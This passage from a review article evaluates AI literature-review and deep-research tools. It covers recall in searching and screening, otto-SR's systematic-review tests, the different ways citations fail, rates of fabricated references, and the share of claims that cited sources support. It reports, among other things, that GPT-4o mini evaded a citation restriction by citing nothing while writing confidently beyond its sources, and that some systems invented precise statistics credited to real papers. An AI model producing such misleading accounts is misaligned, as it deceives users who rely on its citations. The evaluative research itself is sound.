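Each tool then wrote a synthesis organized around ten themes, such as where the air comes from and what researchers disagree about. Two experts scored the syntheses from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool wrote each one. Reviewer A was Schultz himself, and Reviewer B was Anderson-Frey, a severe-storm specialist who had no part in the 2025 review.

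| Tool | A: accuracy | A: insight | A: mean of all five criteria | B: accuracy | B: insight | B: mean of all five criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.68 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.78 |
| Codex | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.34 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.92 |
| Claude Code | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.32 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.82 |

Both experts rated every synthesis higher for accuracy than for insight, although for Claude Code the gap in Schultz's scores was tiny. Schultz put Claude Code well ahead of the other tools, while Anderson-Frey put Codex first by a margin too small to mean much. They gave the same score only 24% of the time. If two specialists differ this much over the same text, one expert's ratings are a poor basis for ranking AI tools.

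Their written comments are more informative. The tools were prompted not to call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it, yet NotebookLM's output described "absolute consensus" on one theme. Schultz noticed that the output of all three tools was unusually confident when they were asked where the literature agreed. One synthesis described the plume as warm and moist. Several of the 102 articles do the same, but the original definition describes warm, dry air above a moist layer. A reader who checked that sentence against its source might well have found support for it, and only an expert would have known that the source was also wrong.

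NotebookLM used two direct quotations in its synthesis and cited both incorrectly. One came from a referee's comment on a manuscript, but NotebookLM attributed it to the published article. The other had the wrong page number. Codex used no direct quotations. Claude Code quoted extensively, and Schultz found no misquotations among the ones he checked.

Al Kalbani and colleagues blame the lack of insight partly on their own prompt. It required a source and page for every claim and penalized unsupported statements, but included no instruction to interpret the findings, so the safest course was to report what each paper said. Strict rules about evidence may therefore make AI literature reviews accurate but short on insight. The prompt also helped the tools, because four of its ten themes came from problems that the human review had already identified.

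The AI systems did better at proposing future research. Codex and Claude Code both identified gaps close to those in the human review, such as the need to trace the origin of the air across many events. NotebookLM mostly repeated gaps that individual papers had pointed out.

The test covered one topic, and each tool did each task once. The tools were general-purpose products on entry-level paid plans, in the versions available in July and August 2026. The human review had been public for more than a year by then, so it may have been in the models' training data. Even so, few other tests let readers see at which stage the work went wrong.

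### Experts' preferences in the OpenScholar test

OpenScholar's results look much better for AI. Asai and colleagues built ScholarQABench, a test with 2,967 questions written by experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. Doctoral students and postdocs wrote full answers to 208 of the questions, spending about an hour on each. Sixteen scientists then compared AI-written answers with 108 of the human ones.

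With so few human answers, the 51% preference for OpenScholar on its small open model is effectively a tie. The 70% preference for the version with GPT-4o is more informative, because the scientists preferred GPT-4o's answers only 32% of the time when it ran without OpenScholar's search and revision steps. This difference suggests that the system around a model can matter as much as the model.

All the models in the comparison date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. They also measure preference, not accuracy, and nobody had a complete list of the papers a good answer should cite, like the one Schultz had for the plume.

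The human competitor was also a single junior researcher with one hour to work. Such a researcher is a reasonable stand-in for the colleague a busy scientist might ask, so the result supports the practical view. It can't show that OpenScholar matches a team that spends two years on a question.

### Attempts to automate systematic reviews

Several groups have tried to match such a team. The best-known system is otto-SR, which Christian Cao and colleagues describe in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. The system picks out the eligible studies from search results and extracts their data.

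Cao and colleagues first tested screening on 32,357 records from five reviews, treating the original reviewers' final decisions as correct. They report sensitivity, or recall, and specificity, the share of ineligible records that a screener correctly rejects. Otto-SR had a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.9%, compared with 81.7% and 98.1% for graduate-level human researchers given the same task.

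Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, of which 50 are eligible. At these rates, otto-SR would find about 48 of the 50, and human reviewers would find about 41. But otto-SR would also select about 209 ineligible studies, and the reviewers about 189. Four in five of the studies otto-SR selected would be ineligible, so someone would still have to check its selections.

In data extraction, otto-SR was right for 93.1% of 4,495 data points and the human reviewers for 79.7%. Their error rate of about 20% is somewhat worse than usual, since *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites research suggesting that about 15% of the data items in systematic reviews contain errors, most of them minor. The human screeners also missed 18% of eligible studies, compared with the 13% that Flemyng and colleagues cite for one person screening abstracts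 alone. These figures come from different reviews and aren't strictly comparable, but otto-SR may have been compared with rather weak human reviewers.

The study used otto-SR to try to reproduce and update all 12 reviews in an issue of Cochrane reviews, starting from 146,276 records. In the typical review, otto-SR wrongly excluded no studies. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, though some of the additional studies may have appeared after the original searches. With the new data, the main result became statistically significant in two reviews and lost its significance in one. If the added data are correct, readers of those three reviews had been relying on results that change with fuller evidence.

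The project's web page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, gives the original summary from June 2025. In it, Cao and colleagues put the time at two days for work that normally takes about 12 work-years. They also claimed "superhuman performance" and said that LLMs could carry out reviews autonomously. The later summary drops these two claims. It explains that two people reviewed all the discrepancies and that the changed results came from the data they checked.

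*AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews* (Price 2025), an extract from *Nature*'s news coverage, includes an objection from Justin Clark of Bond University that otto-SR did only two of the big tasks in a review. It didn't design the review, search for studies, assess their risk of bias, analyse the data or write up the results. Cao and colleagues have since added risk-of-bias assessment, and report close agreement with human judgments on two of the three standard checklists and somewhat weaker agreement on the third. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the tool had not been released as of 2026, so outsiders can't easily test any of this.

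Other developers have automated the whole sequence, including the search and the statistics. In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) asked their system whether messages written by LLMs are more persuasive than messages written by people, and compared its answer with a human meta-analysis. The system included five of the seven studies in the human meta-analysis. Its search missed one, and it couldn't obtain the PDF of the other. It also added three studies, one of which didn't belong because it was about which messages people preferred.

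The two meta-analyses measured the effect in Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. AutoSynthesis estimated it at 0.143, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.059 to 0.226, and the human authors estimated it at 0.020. Taherinezhad and colleagues call this close agreement because the difference is within a tolerance of 0.20 that earlier researchers had used. But that tolerance is larger than either estimate, and the human estimate lies outside AutoSynthesis's interval. A user who read the human analysis would conclude that LLMs and people are about equally persuasive, while one who read the automated analysis would conclude that LLMs have a small but real advantage.

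The system retrieved only 28 candidate records, partly because its developers capped the number from each source to save money. The 12 Cochrane reviews in the otto-SR test averaged about 12,000 records each. Taherinezhad and colleagues don't propose replacing expert reviewers, and they think their system is most promising for updating good existing reviews.

*Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce a network meta-analysis, which compares several treatments at once. The AI agents found 22 of the original 29 trials, and the other seven were missing from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register. The agents also identified 17 further studies as eligible. As in the Spanish plume test, they did well within the sources they could reach but missed what was outside them.

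The strongest criticism comes from people who have tried to use such tools. In Nature's *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews*, Cochrane's editor-in-chief reports that both the current tools and the people operating them need long periods of training, and that using the tools for a review has so far taken longer than doing the work by hand. This conflicts less with otto-SR's two days than it may seem, because that figure leaves out much of the work around screening and extraction. The editor also worries that private companies own most of the tools and keep their workings secret, so nobody can check whether a tool favors trials with good results for a particular drug company.

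Most of the favorable evidence comes from the tools' developers. Knowledgespeak reported in February 2026 that Cochrane considers this and flawed methods to be weaknesses of the existing evaluations. *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes another automated system, lists the evidence behind six tools. The evidence for two of them is internal testing, and meta-pipe itself had no evidence yet. In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, including Cao, found that published evaluations rarely included safeguards that a reader could verify.

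### Elicit, and whether a second search returns the same papers

Elicit is one of the few commercial products that outsiders have tested repeatedly. The company behind it advertises a sensitivity of 97% for screening abstracts and 99.5% for screening full texts. Independent researchers have instead tested whether Elicit's search finds the studies included in completed systematic reviews. According to the AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects claims about such tools and links to the studies behind them, Elicit's searches had higher precision but lower sensitivity than the searches done for the reviews. A larger share of Elicit's results was relevant, but it missed more of the relevant studies. That may suit a student who needs a few good papers, but it is a serious defect if the aim is to include every eligible trial.

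The company's figures and the independent ones are compatible, because a tool can correctly sort nearly every abstract it receives and still fail to retrieve many of the relevant abstracts.

According to the wiki, Elicit's results also varied when people repeated the same search. Kudelka (2026), in *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, tested four widely available tools for this problem. She asked for up to 20 papers at a time and compared the results of 16 runs with a set found through librarians' methods in Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar. When she used ordinary language, the tools often returned too few papers, and their lists overlapped little with that set. Boolean queries, which join exact search terms with words like AND and OR, gave more records that could be traced. But even then the papers changed from run to run, so a user who repeats a search can get a different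 list even if every paper on it is real and correctly cited.

How much this matters depends on the question. For The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool*, a journalist asked Elicit whether vaccines cause autism, rephrasing the question several times. Each time, Elicit answered that studies consistently found no association. When nearly all the evidence points one way, almost any sample of it leads to the right conclusion. In the coffee example, where the evidence was seven small trials that barely settled the question, leaving out one or two could change the conclusion.

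Leaving out Amore-Coffea, the only trial in that example in which caffeine drinkers had fewer headaches, raises the pooled risk ratio from 1.38 to about 1.57 by the same formula, and the confidence interval no longer includes 1. If an AI system included the trial one day and missed it another, two users who asked the same question could get opposite answers about statistical significance, each supported by genuine citations. *Evaluating the Methodological Quality of Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Systematic Reviews*, a study protocol, calls for running each model five times on each task to measure this variation. Most of the tests described so far relied on a single run.

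Margaret Foster, who directs evidence synthesis services at a Texas A&M University library, told The New Republic that AI gives users a "false sense that everything has been searched". People also miss papers when they search, but a librarian who reads a published search strategy can see which database is missing.

### Why recall ranges from 21% to 97%

Otto-SR found nearly 97% of eligible studies in its screening test. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven deep research agents found 21% of the papers that experts had cited on a topic. Three newer agents tested later raised this only to 25%, mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision.

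The largest part of the difference is between screening and searching. In a screening test, researchers hand the model a pile of records that already contains the right answers. Even older models do well at this. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, which covers five reviews, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash kept between 90% and 100% of the eligible studies when they screened titles and abstracts. A deep research agent has to find the records first. The two rates multiply:

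$$\text{overall recall} = \text{recall of the search} \times \text{recall of the screening}$$

If a search finds 41% of the relevant papers, as Codex's first search did, and the screening keeps 97% of those, the user ends up with 40%. A library login could double that share, whereas perfect screening would raise it only to 41%.

The form of the question also matters. "Which articles contain the phrase *Spanish plume*?" has a definite answer that anyone with the full texts can check. The *TaxoBench* agents had to identify the important literature on a topic, and what counts as important is a matter of judgment. A second expert covering the same topic would cite some different papers, and without knowing how many, it is hard to say how bad 21% is. An agent that found 60% might be doing as well as anyone could.

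Some measures make AI look more accurate than it is because most records are irrelevant. *MetaSyn* (2026) tests systems on 86 meta-analyses from Nature's family of journals. One system made the correct screening decision for 96% of records but found only 45% of the studies that the human authors had included. When only a few records in thousands are eligible, a program that rejected everything would also be right almost every time. The same system got the direction of the published finding right in 59% of cases, so a score for coverage doesn't measure how often the conclusion is correct.

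Most tests treat an existing human review as the truth and count every departure from it as a mistake. This penalizes an AI system for finding an eligible study that the human reviewers missed, as otto-SR may have done many times. These tests can also overrate AI systems, because published reviews and articles discussing them are probably in the models' training data, and a model trained on the answer has an advantage it would lack on a new question. Taherinezhad and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own test but consider it small because ordinary software does the final calculations.

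### A comparison that would settle the matter

A convincing test would start with perhaps fifty questions that no published review has answered. For each question, one experienced team would do a systematic review by hand, another would use AI, and an AI system would work alone, all with access to the same databases. The AI system would run several times on each question. Independent experts would then combine all the studies found and decide which were eligible, without knowing who had found them, so that errors by the human teams and the AI would be equally likely to be caught. The researchers would compare recall, errors in the data, pooled estimates and ratings of certainty, and count all the hours worked, including those spent correcting the AI.

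Cochrane has begun a study comparing AI tools with human-only work inside real reviews. *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* is the protocol. Cochrane plans to include roughly 15 review updates by their usual author teams. Tahmasebi and colleagues explain that the design comes from drug trials in which several treatments share one control group and researchers can add or drop a treatment along the way. This flexibility suits AI because a tool tested in a conventional trial may be obsolete before the results appear. Cochrane chose the tools from 48 submissions, and slides published by the US National Academies show that Laser AI and Nested Knowledge ranked highest.

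CESAR should show whether AI helps trained reviewers, and whether it saves them time once they have checked its work. Its results will apply much less to a nurse who types a question into a chatbot, because the nurse has no author team to catch the mistakes. Testing the practical view would require adding a group of nurses, policy analysts and other non-specialists to the experiment. Half would use an AI literature reviewer and half an ordinary search engine, for thirty minutes each. The experts would then score these participants' final beliefs, and their confidence in them, against the finished systematic review.

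## Whether citations support the claims attached to them

An AI literature reviewer can find the right papers and still misreport what is in them. How often this happens matters a lot to a policy analyst who has forty-five minutes to check fifteen cited claims. The rate is hard to measure, partly because a citation can fail in several ways and a check that catches one may miss the others.

### How a citation can fail

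Suppose an AI-written answer contains the sentence "Caffeinated coffee causes headaches in adults", followed by a reference. The reference could be bad in any of these ways:

| Failure | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The work does not exist | The LLM made up the title and authors | Search for the title in a database of papers |
| The details are wrong | The trial is real, but the year and first author belong to another paper | Compare the reference with the database record |
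| The work is on the topic but does not support the claim | The paper is about headaches in people who *stop* drinking coffee | Read the paper |
| The work supports a weaker claim | The trial found more headaches with caffeine, but chance could explain the difference | Read the results closely |
| The work only repeats another source | The paper mentions the finding in its introduction and cites an older trial for it | Follow the paper's own reference |
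| The journal has retracted the work | The trial supports the claim, but the journal withdrew it over faked data | Look it up in a list of retractions |

A link checker opens each web address and records whether a page comes back. It catches some failures of the first two kinds because it detects invented or mistyped addresses, but it misses an invented title that the LLM has attached to a working address. It also usually misses the other four kinds, which involve real papers, usually with working links.

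A source can also support a claim and still be unsuitable for the user. For example, a study of rats may fully support a claim about rats but not help a nurse. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, treats suitability as a separate question that depends on what the user means to do.

Some citation errors matter much more than others. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, give examples of a major and a minor error from medical journals. The major error was citing sources that did not mention Korsakoff's syndrome to support a claim that people with the syndrome have intact immediate memory span. The minor error was reporting 42 patients when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, draw finer distinctions. They labelled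 1,453 citations by hand, sorted the bad ones into nine categories and wrote an explanation for each.

### Invented references and wrong details

LLMs that answer from memory still invent references, though probably less often than the 2024 models that Asai and colleagues tested. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten LLMs for references in four fields, without letting them search, and looked up 69,557 citations in three databases. The share classed as fabricated ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The true rates are probably a little lower, because a model with web access rechecked 75 of the supposed fabrications and found that eight were real.

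Newer models did not always do better, since Claude Haiku 4.5 invented more references than its predecessor, Haiku 3.5. All ten models did worse, by 12 to 24 percentage points, when Naser asked for recent papers instead of foundational ones, and many people want recent papers from an AI literature reviewer. Asking several models helps, since 95.6% of the works that at least three of them named did exist, but looking up the title is simpler.

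Naser included no flagship model from OpenAI or Anthropic. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) covers larger and newer models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and concludes that the references they generate are still unreliable. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (Mobini, Algaba and Ginis, 2026) reports that people can verify more of GPT-5.5's references when the model reasons longer.

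Wrong details are common even when the paper exists. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* compares the model's references on orthopedic surgery with the records in PubMed, a medical database. Only 49.34% of the references had every detail right. A misspelled name counted as much as a wrong journal, so many of the faulty references may still have led readers to the right paper. The graders did not check whether the papers supported the claims.

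Retrieval removes most of the problem of fabricated citations. OpenEvidence is an AI tool for doctors that writes its answers from documents it fetches. *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined all 4,979 citations in the tool's answers to 150 prompts and found none that could be confirmed as fabricated. The study did not test whether the cited papers supported the claims, which is now the more important test for a system that searches.

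### Retracted papers

A cited paper can exist and support the claim attached to it even though it has been retracted. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three LLMs the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. All the papers had attracted a lot of public attention, so the models had a good chance of learning about the retractions in training, but they still classed 82% to 88% of the papers as not retracted. A common reason was that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, which suggests that the models relied on the text they were given and not on anything they had learned. When Thelwall gave the models the full text of papers in good standing, they wrongly called a paper retracted in only about one of every 900 usable answers.

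Thelwall ran the models offline. A system that searches could look up each paper, if its developers make it do so. The title alone may be enough, because publishers sometimes add "RETRACTED:" to it, and Thelwall's models gave the right answer eight times out of nine when they had. But OpenScholar's store of papers, for example, would still have the old title of any paper retracted after the store was last updated. Checking every citation against an up-to-date list of retractions would fix most of this, and it is far easier than judging whether a paper supports a claim.

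### How researchers measure support

Judging whether a citation supports a claim requires reading the source. A long report may have a hundred citations, so most researchers now leave the reading to software, which follows roughly the same steps each time.

An automated citation check first splits the answer into separate claims. "Caffeine raised the risk of headaches by 38%, mostly in women" contains two, and a source might support the first but not the second. The check then identifies which claims need a citation and fetches the cited sources. Finally, an LLM judges whether each claim's source supports it.

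*Understanding before verifying* (2026) adds a step near the start, in which an LLM restates the claim in a standard form. A sentence such as "It also worked in older patients" is hard to check without knowing what "it" refers to. After an LLM picks out the relevant evidence, the software matches it to the exact wording of the cited paper, because LLMs sometimes change a few words or merge two fragments when they copy a passage.

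Researchers usually summarize the judgments in two scores:

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{claims that their citations support}}{\text{claims that need a citation}}$$

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations relevant to their claims}}{\text{all citations}}$$

Citation recall is the share of the claims needing a citation that are supported by the sources cited for them. It is unrelated to search recall, which is the share of relevant papers that a search finds. If 20 claims in an answer need a citation, 18 have one, and the sources support 15 of those, citation recall is 75%. A researcher who ignores the two uncited claims would report 83% for the same answer, so published figures are hard to compare without knowing what the researchers divided by.

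Citation precision can be a lenient measure. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training deep research agents, a citation passes if the source supports "some key points" of the statement. A citation could therefore pass even if its source supports only a weaker version of the statement.

In 2025, Wu and colleagues used an automated check called SourceCheckup on medical answers from seven LLMs. Al Kalbani and colleagues report that between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, the sources failed to support about 30% of individual statements. The percentage is higher for whole answers because a single unsupported statement means the answer is not fully supported. If each statement has a 70% chance of being supported, only about 17% of five-statement answers will be fully supported.

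Al Kalbani and colleagues also mention work by van Dort and Heuss (2026), who examined the internals of a model that writes from retrieved documents. They found that whether the model attached a citation to a statement was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. A well-placed citation is therefore weak evidence that the model used that source.

### Working links and unsupported claims

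*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) is the most detailed comparison of deep research agents. It tested 14 LLMs that searched the web and wrote reports with citations. A program then extracted every claim with its link and checked whether the link worked. An LLM judged whether the page was relevant to the claim, and separately whether it supported the claim's specific facts, numbers and dates.

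| Model | Queries that produced a cited report | Working links | Relevant sources | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
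| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

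For all models except the three open-source ones (Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B), at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of sources were relevant, but the sources supported only 39% to 77% of claims. A user who clicks a few links to see whether they look right will probably be satisfied, even though the sources may not support the claims. At these rates, three or four of the analyst's fifteen claims would be unsupported with the best model, and nine with GPT-5 Mini.

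Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls, meaning searches and similar actions, that two of the models could make.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: supported claims | Claude Opus 4.6: supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

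Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout, so the agents kept finding suitable pages but reported them less and less accurately. Onweller and colleagues suspect that a model combining many passages mixes up which fact came from which passage. If they are right, the extra searches needed to find every eligible study would also add mistakes.

### How far to trust these figures

The scores in the table depend heavily on the AI judge. Onweller and colleagues adjusted theirs after people had reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgments, but they don't name the model. Some of the same researchers later tested eight LLMs as judges in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026). They built a long report with 624 pairs of claims and citations and deliberately introduced errors into about 60% of the claims. The judges caught about 86% of the subtlest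 kinds of error and nearly all of the crudest. But they also wrongly rejected between 18% and 47% of the claims that the sources did support, and a judge that does this would make every model in the table look worse than it is.

The scores in the table limit how much the judge's harshness can explain. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8%, so even if all its claims were sound, the judge rejected no more than 23.2% of sound claims. If the judge was equally harsh on GPT-5.4, which scored 47.7%, that model's true rate would be at most 62% (0.477 ÷ 0.768), and over a third of its claims would still be unsound.

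The scoring rules were also strict. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the preceding uncited sentences. If a model wrote two sentences of background and then a cited finding, the background counted as two unsupported claims. The judge checked each citation separately, so a sentence that took one fact from each of two papers could fail twice, and uncertain cases counted as failures.

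Some of these failures would hardly bother a reader. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that another source cited in the same answer supported many claims. The reader has to find that source, but the LLM did not make the claim up.

A more serious possibility is that the judge received too little of each source. For the relevance test, Onweller and colleagues cut every page to 5,000 characters, or about 800 words. They don't say whether they did the same for the test of support. If they did, the judge would have received little more than the abstract and introduction of a scientific paper, and would have rejected accurate claims taken from the results section. Agents that search more may also read further into each page and write longer passages between citations, so the scoring could account for part of the decline in the second experiment.

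The sample was probably also smaller than it appears. The paper mentions 130 queries, but every percentage in the first column is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 queries per model. Onweller and colleagues give neither the number of claims nor confidence intervals for the second experiment. A report written after two tool calls is likely to cite few sources, so the high starting figures may rest on few claims. Since support fell for both models, the direction of the change is more believable than its size. The queries were also general, not specifically about scientific papers.

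All 14 models are now old, and it is unclear how the strongest current ones would do on the same test. More recently, *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reported that the cited sources fail to support one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews, the short answers that appear with its search results. About 89% of claims are therefore supported, compared with less than half for the two Gemini models in the table. Much of this gap may come from the scoring or the task, since summarizing a few pages in a paragraph is easier than writing a long report.

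### Where the errors enter

In many deep research systems, several LLM agents, each with its own instructions, divide the work. Searchers summarize web pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan et al., 2026) traced unsupported sentences in reports from three open-source systems to the agent that introduced the error. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

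Agents that summarized one document at a time made few mistakes. In MS-Agent, fewer than 1% of the sentences in such summaries contained a mistake. In AI-Q, the searcher summarized all the results of a query together, and 62% of its sentences contained a mistake. The researcher combined those summaries, and 71% of its sentences contained a mistake. This fits the suspicion that models lose track of facts when they merge many sources, but it doesn't prove it, because both AI-Q and MS-Agent also gave the earlier steps to weaker models.

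In AI-Q's final reports, 84.7% of the errors came from the orchestrator. About 31% of all the errors were hallucinations, which Hirsch and colleagues define as statements that the agent's own inputs did not fully support. The rest were citation errors. For example, the orchestrator used a note that had no citation, or copied a finding correctly but dropped the reference. The two kinds of error look much the same to a user who clicks the link, but a developer can fix a dropped reference more easily than a hallucination because the right source is still in the system's records.

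The other two systems failed differently. Some of MS-Agent's citations pointed to its own internal notes instead of a source. TrajectoryKit ran on a much smaller model, and its orchestrator often invented precise statistics and attributed them to real sources that did not contain them. Such precision usually makes a claim look more trustworthy.

Hirsch and colleagues also used an AI judge. On a sample of 50 sentences from AI-Q, it gave the same verdict as human annotators 76% of the time.

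### How often human authors make the same mistakes

Baethge and Jergas combined 46 studies in which researchers had compared about 32,000 citations in medical writing with their sources. They found that 16.9% of the citations were wrong in some way and 8.0% were seriously wrong. In 5.3% of cases, writers had cited a paper that only repeated someone else's finding. Results varied widely between studies, but the average error rate has not improved since the 1980s.

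Their earlier estimate, in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), put the total higher, at 25.4%. Many of the studies had counted references rather than individual citations, although authors often cite the same reference several times. Correcting for this lowers the 2015 figure to 17%.

At the human rates, a set of fifteen citations would contain two or three errors, one of them serious. Google's short summaries do slightly better, with one or two errors in fifteen, and the deep research agents in Onweller's test do worse. These comparisons are rough because the human studies mostly covered original research articles and rarely reviews, and because human judges may well have given authors the benefit of the doubt where an AI judge would have failed the claim.

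An AI literature reviewer can add its own errors to those in the journal articles it reads. This weakens the practical view's argument that AI is good enough if it matches human authors, since the analyst would otherwise read articles with just as many errors. Suppose the AI takes a claim about an earlier trial from a paper's introduction. If introductions describe such trials correctly 83% of the time and the AI reports the introductions correctly 89% of the time, the claim will match the original trial only about 74% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Cochrane's reviewers avoid this problem by extracting data from the trials themselves.

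The human rate is also a poor target because it reflects how much checking people have time to do. Few journal editors have time to get every cited paper read. Software can check every citation in a report fairly quickly, so a developer who skips the check can't blame a lack of time, as an editor can.

Long reports need a much lower error rate than people achieve. Take a report with 50 cited claims, each with a 95% chance of support. On average, 2.5 of them fail, and the chance that none fails is

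$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.077$$

or about 8%. For an even chance of a report without a single unsupported claim, each claim would need a 98.6% chance of support. The calculation assumes that errors occur independently. If the LLM misreads one paper and cites it five times, the errors come in clusters, so more reports will be clean and the faulty ones will be worse.

A user who checks only the four most important of the 50 claims in such a report has an 81% chance of finding nothing wrong. Finding nothing wrong is reassuring about those four claims but provides little evidence about the other 46.

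### Remedies

One remedy is to have the LLM quote the passage it relied on. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measures how many clinical claims come with a quotation that matches the source word for word. For Claude Opus 5 the share was 98%, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash it was 100%. For the older GPT-4.1 mini, it was between 34% and 63%, depending on how loosely the researchers matched quotations to claims. An ordinary text search can quickly confirm that a quotation appears in the source, without an AI judge.

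A genuine quotation may still not support the claim. Hirsch and colleagues found that 4% to 6% of the snippets two of the systems copied from sources were misleading or unclear without the surrounding text. Users should therefore be able to open the source at the quoted passage.

Developers could put the quotations in a table, with one row for each claim, the passage that supports it, the page number and whether the journal has retracted the paper. A claim with no supporting passage would be easier to notice there than in prose. Most of the quotations in the Spanish plume test were genuine, which suggests that current tools can fill in such a table. The test also suggests that users shouldn't rely on the tools to determine what each passage shows.

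Another approach is to restrict the LLM to a fixed set of papers. *Paper Pilot* (2026) gave an LLM four real papers and had it write a section on six subtopics. When the system restricted it to those papers, citations to anything else fell to zero. But an LLM can get around any rule about citations by not citing anything. GPT-4o mini did this for all 60 of the subtopics included to test whether it would go beyond its sources, and it wrote about them confidently. A count of fabricated references would have missed this, so citation recall has to include claims with no citation.

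Showing the LLM more of each source also helps. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) tested a model small enough to run on a laptop. When the model saw 1,500 characters of each retrieved paper instead of 400, the share of cited claims that their sources supported rose from 45% to 58%. Chaganti also tried repairing finished reports by removing unsupported claims, rewriting them or moving their citations. All three repairs raised the share of supported claims, but the reports then cited fewer of the papers they should have. Because a system can raise its support rate by claiming less, a high rate means little unless the developer also reports how much of the literature the answer covers.

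Hirsch and colleagues separately tested two small changes to AI-Q: giving the orchestrator snippets from the sources in place of the researcher's notes, and adding an instruction not to use information without a citation. Each raised citation recall from about 65% to 70%, and the snippets also raised citation precision from 88% to 94%. The reports scored about the same for overall quality. The standard errors were three to four percentage points, so the gain in recall could partly be luck, but both changes are easy to make.

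Finally, a second LLM can check the work of the first. Leung and colleagues found that it doesn't have to be an expensive one. The prices of the models they tested differed by a factor of 49, but none was clearly better than the others at judging whether a source supports a claim. Suppose such a verifier catches 90% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 30% of sound ones, which is in line with their results. In the report with 50 claims, it would flag about two of the expected 2.5 unsupported claims, along with 14 sound ones. A user who spent three minutes on each flagged claim would finish in about 50 minutes, instead of the two and a half hours needed to check all 50. The chance that no unsupported claim remains would rise from 8% to about 78%.

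These numbers may be too favorable, because Leung and colleagues planted the errors themselves, and an LLM's own mistakes may be harder to spot. If the system shows flagged claims to the user, a false alarm wastes three minutes. If it deletes them all without telling the user, the user loses 14 sound findings along with the two bad ones.

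## Whether summaries keep the scope and certainty of findings

An AI-written answer can cite a real and relevant paper and still claim more than the researchers found. Often the difference is only a few words, as when "reduced" becomes "reduces" or the answer omits "may" or "in patients over 75". A user who opens the source finds the same drug and outcome there, and can easily miss the change.

### Why one "may" is not enough

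When an AI literature reviewer reports that a drug "may reduce falls", the word "may" could mean that the evidence is weak because the trials were small or badly run. It could also mean that the system is unsure it read the evidence correctly, perhaps because it had only the abstract, or that its search could have missed other trials.

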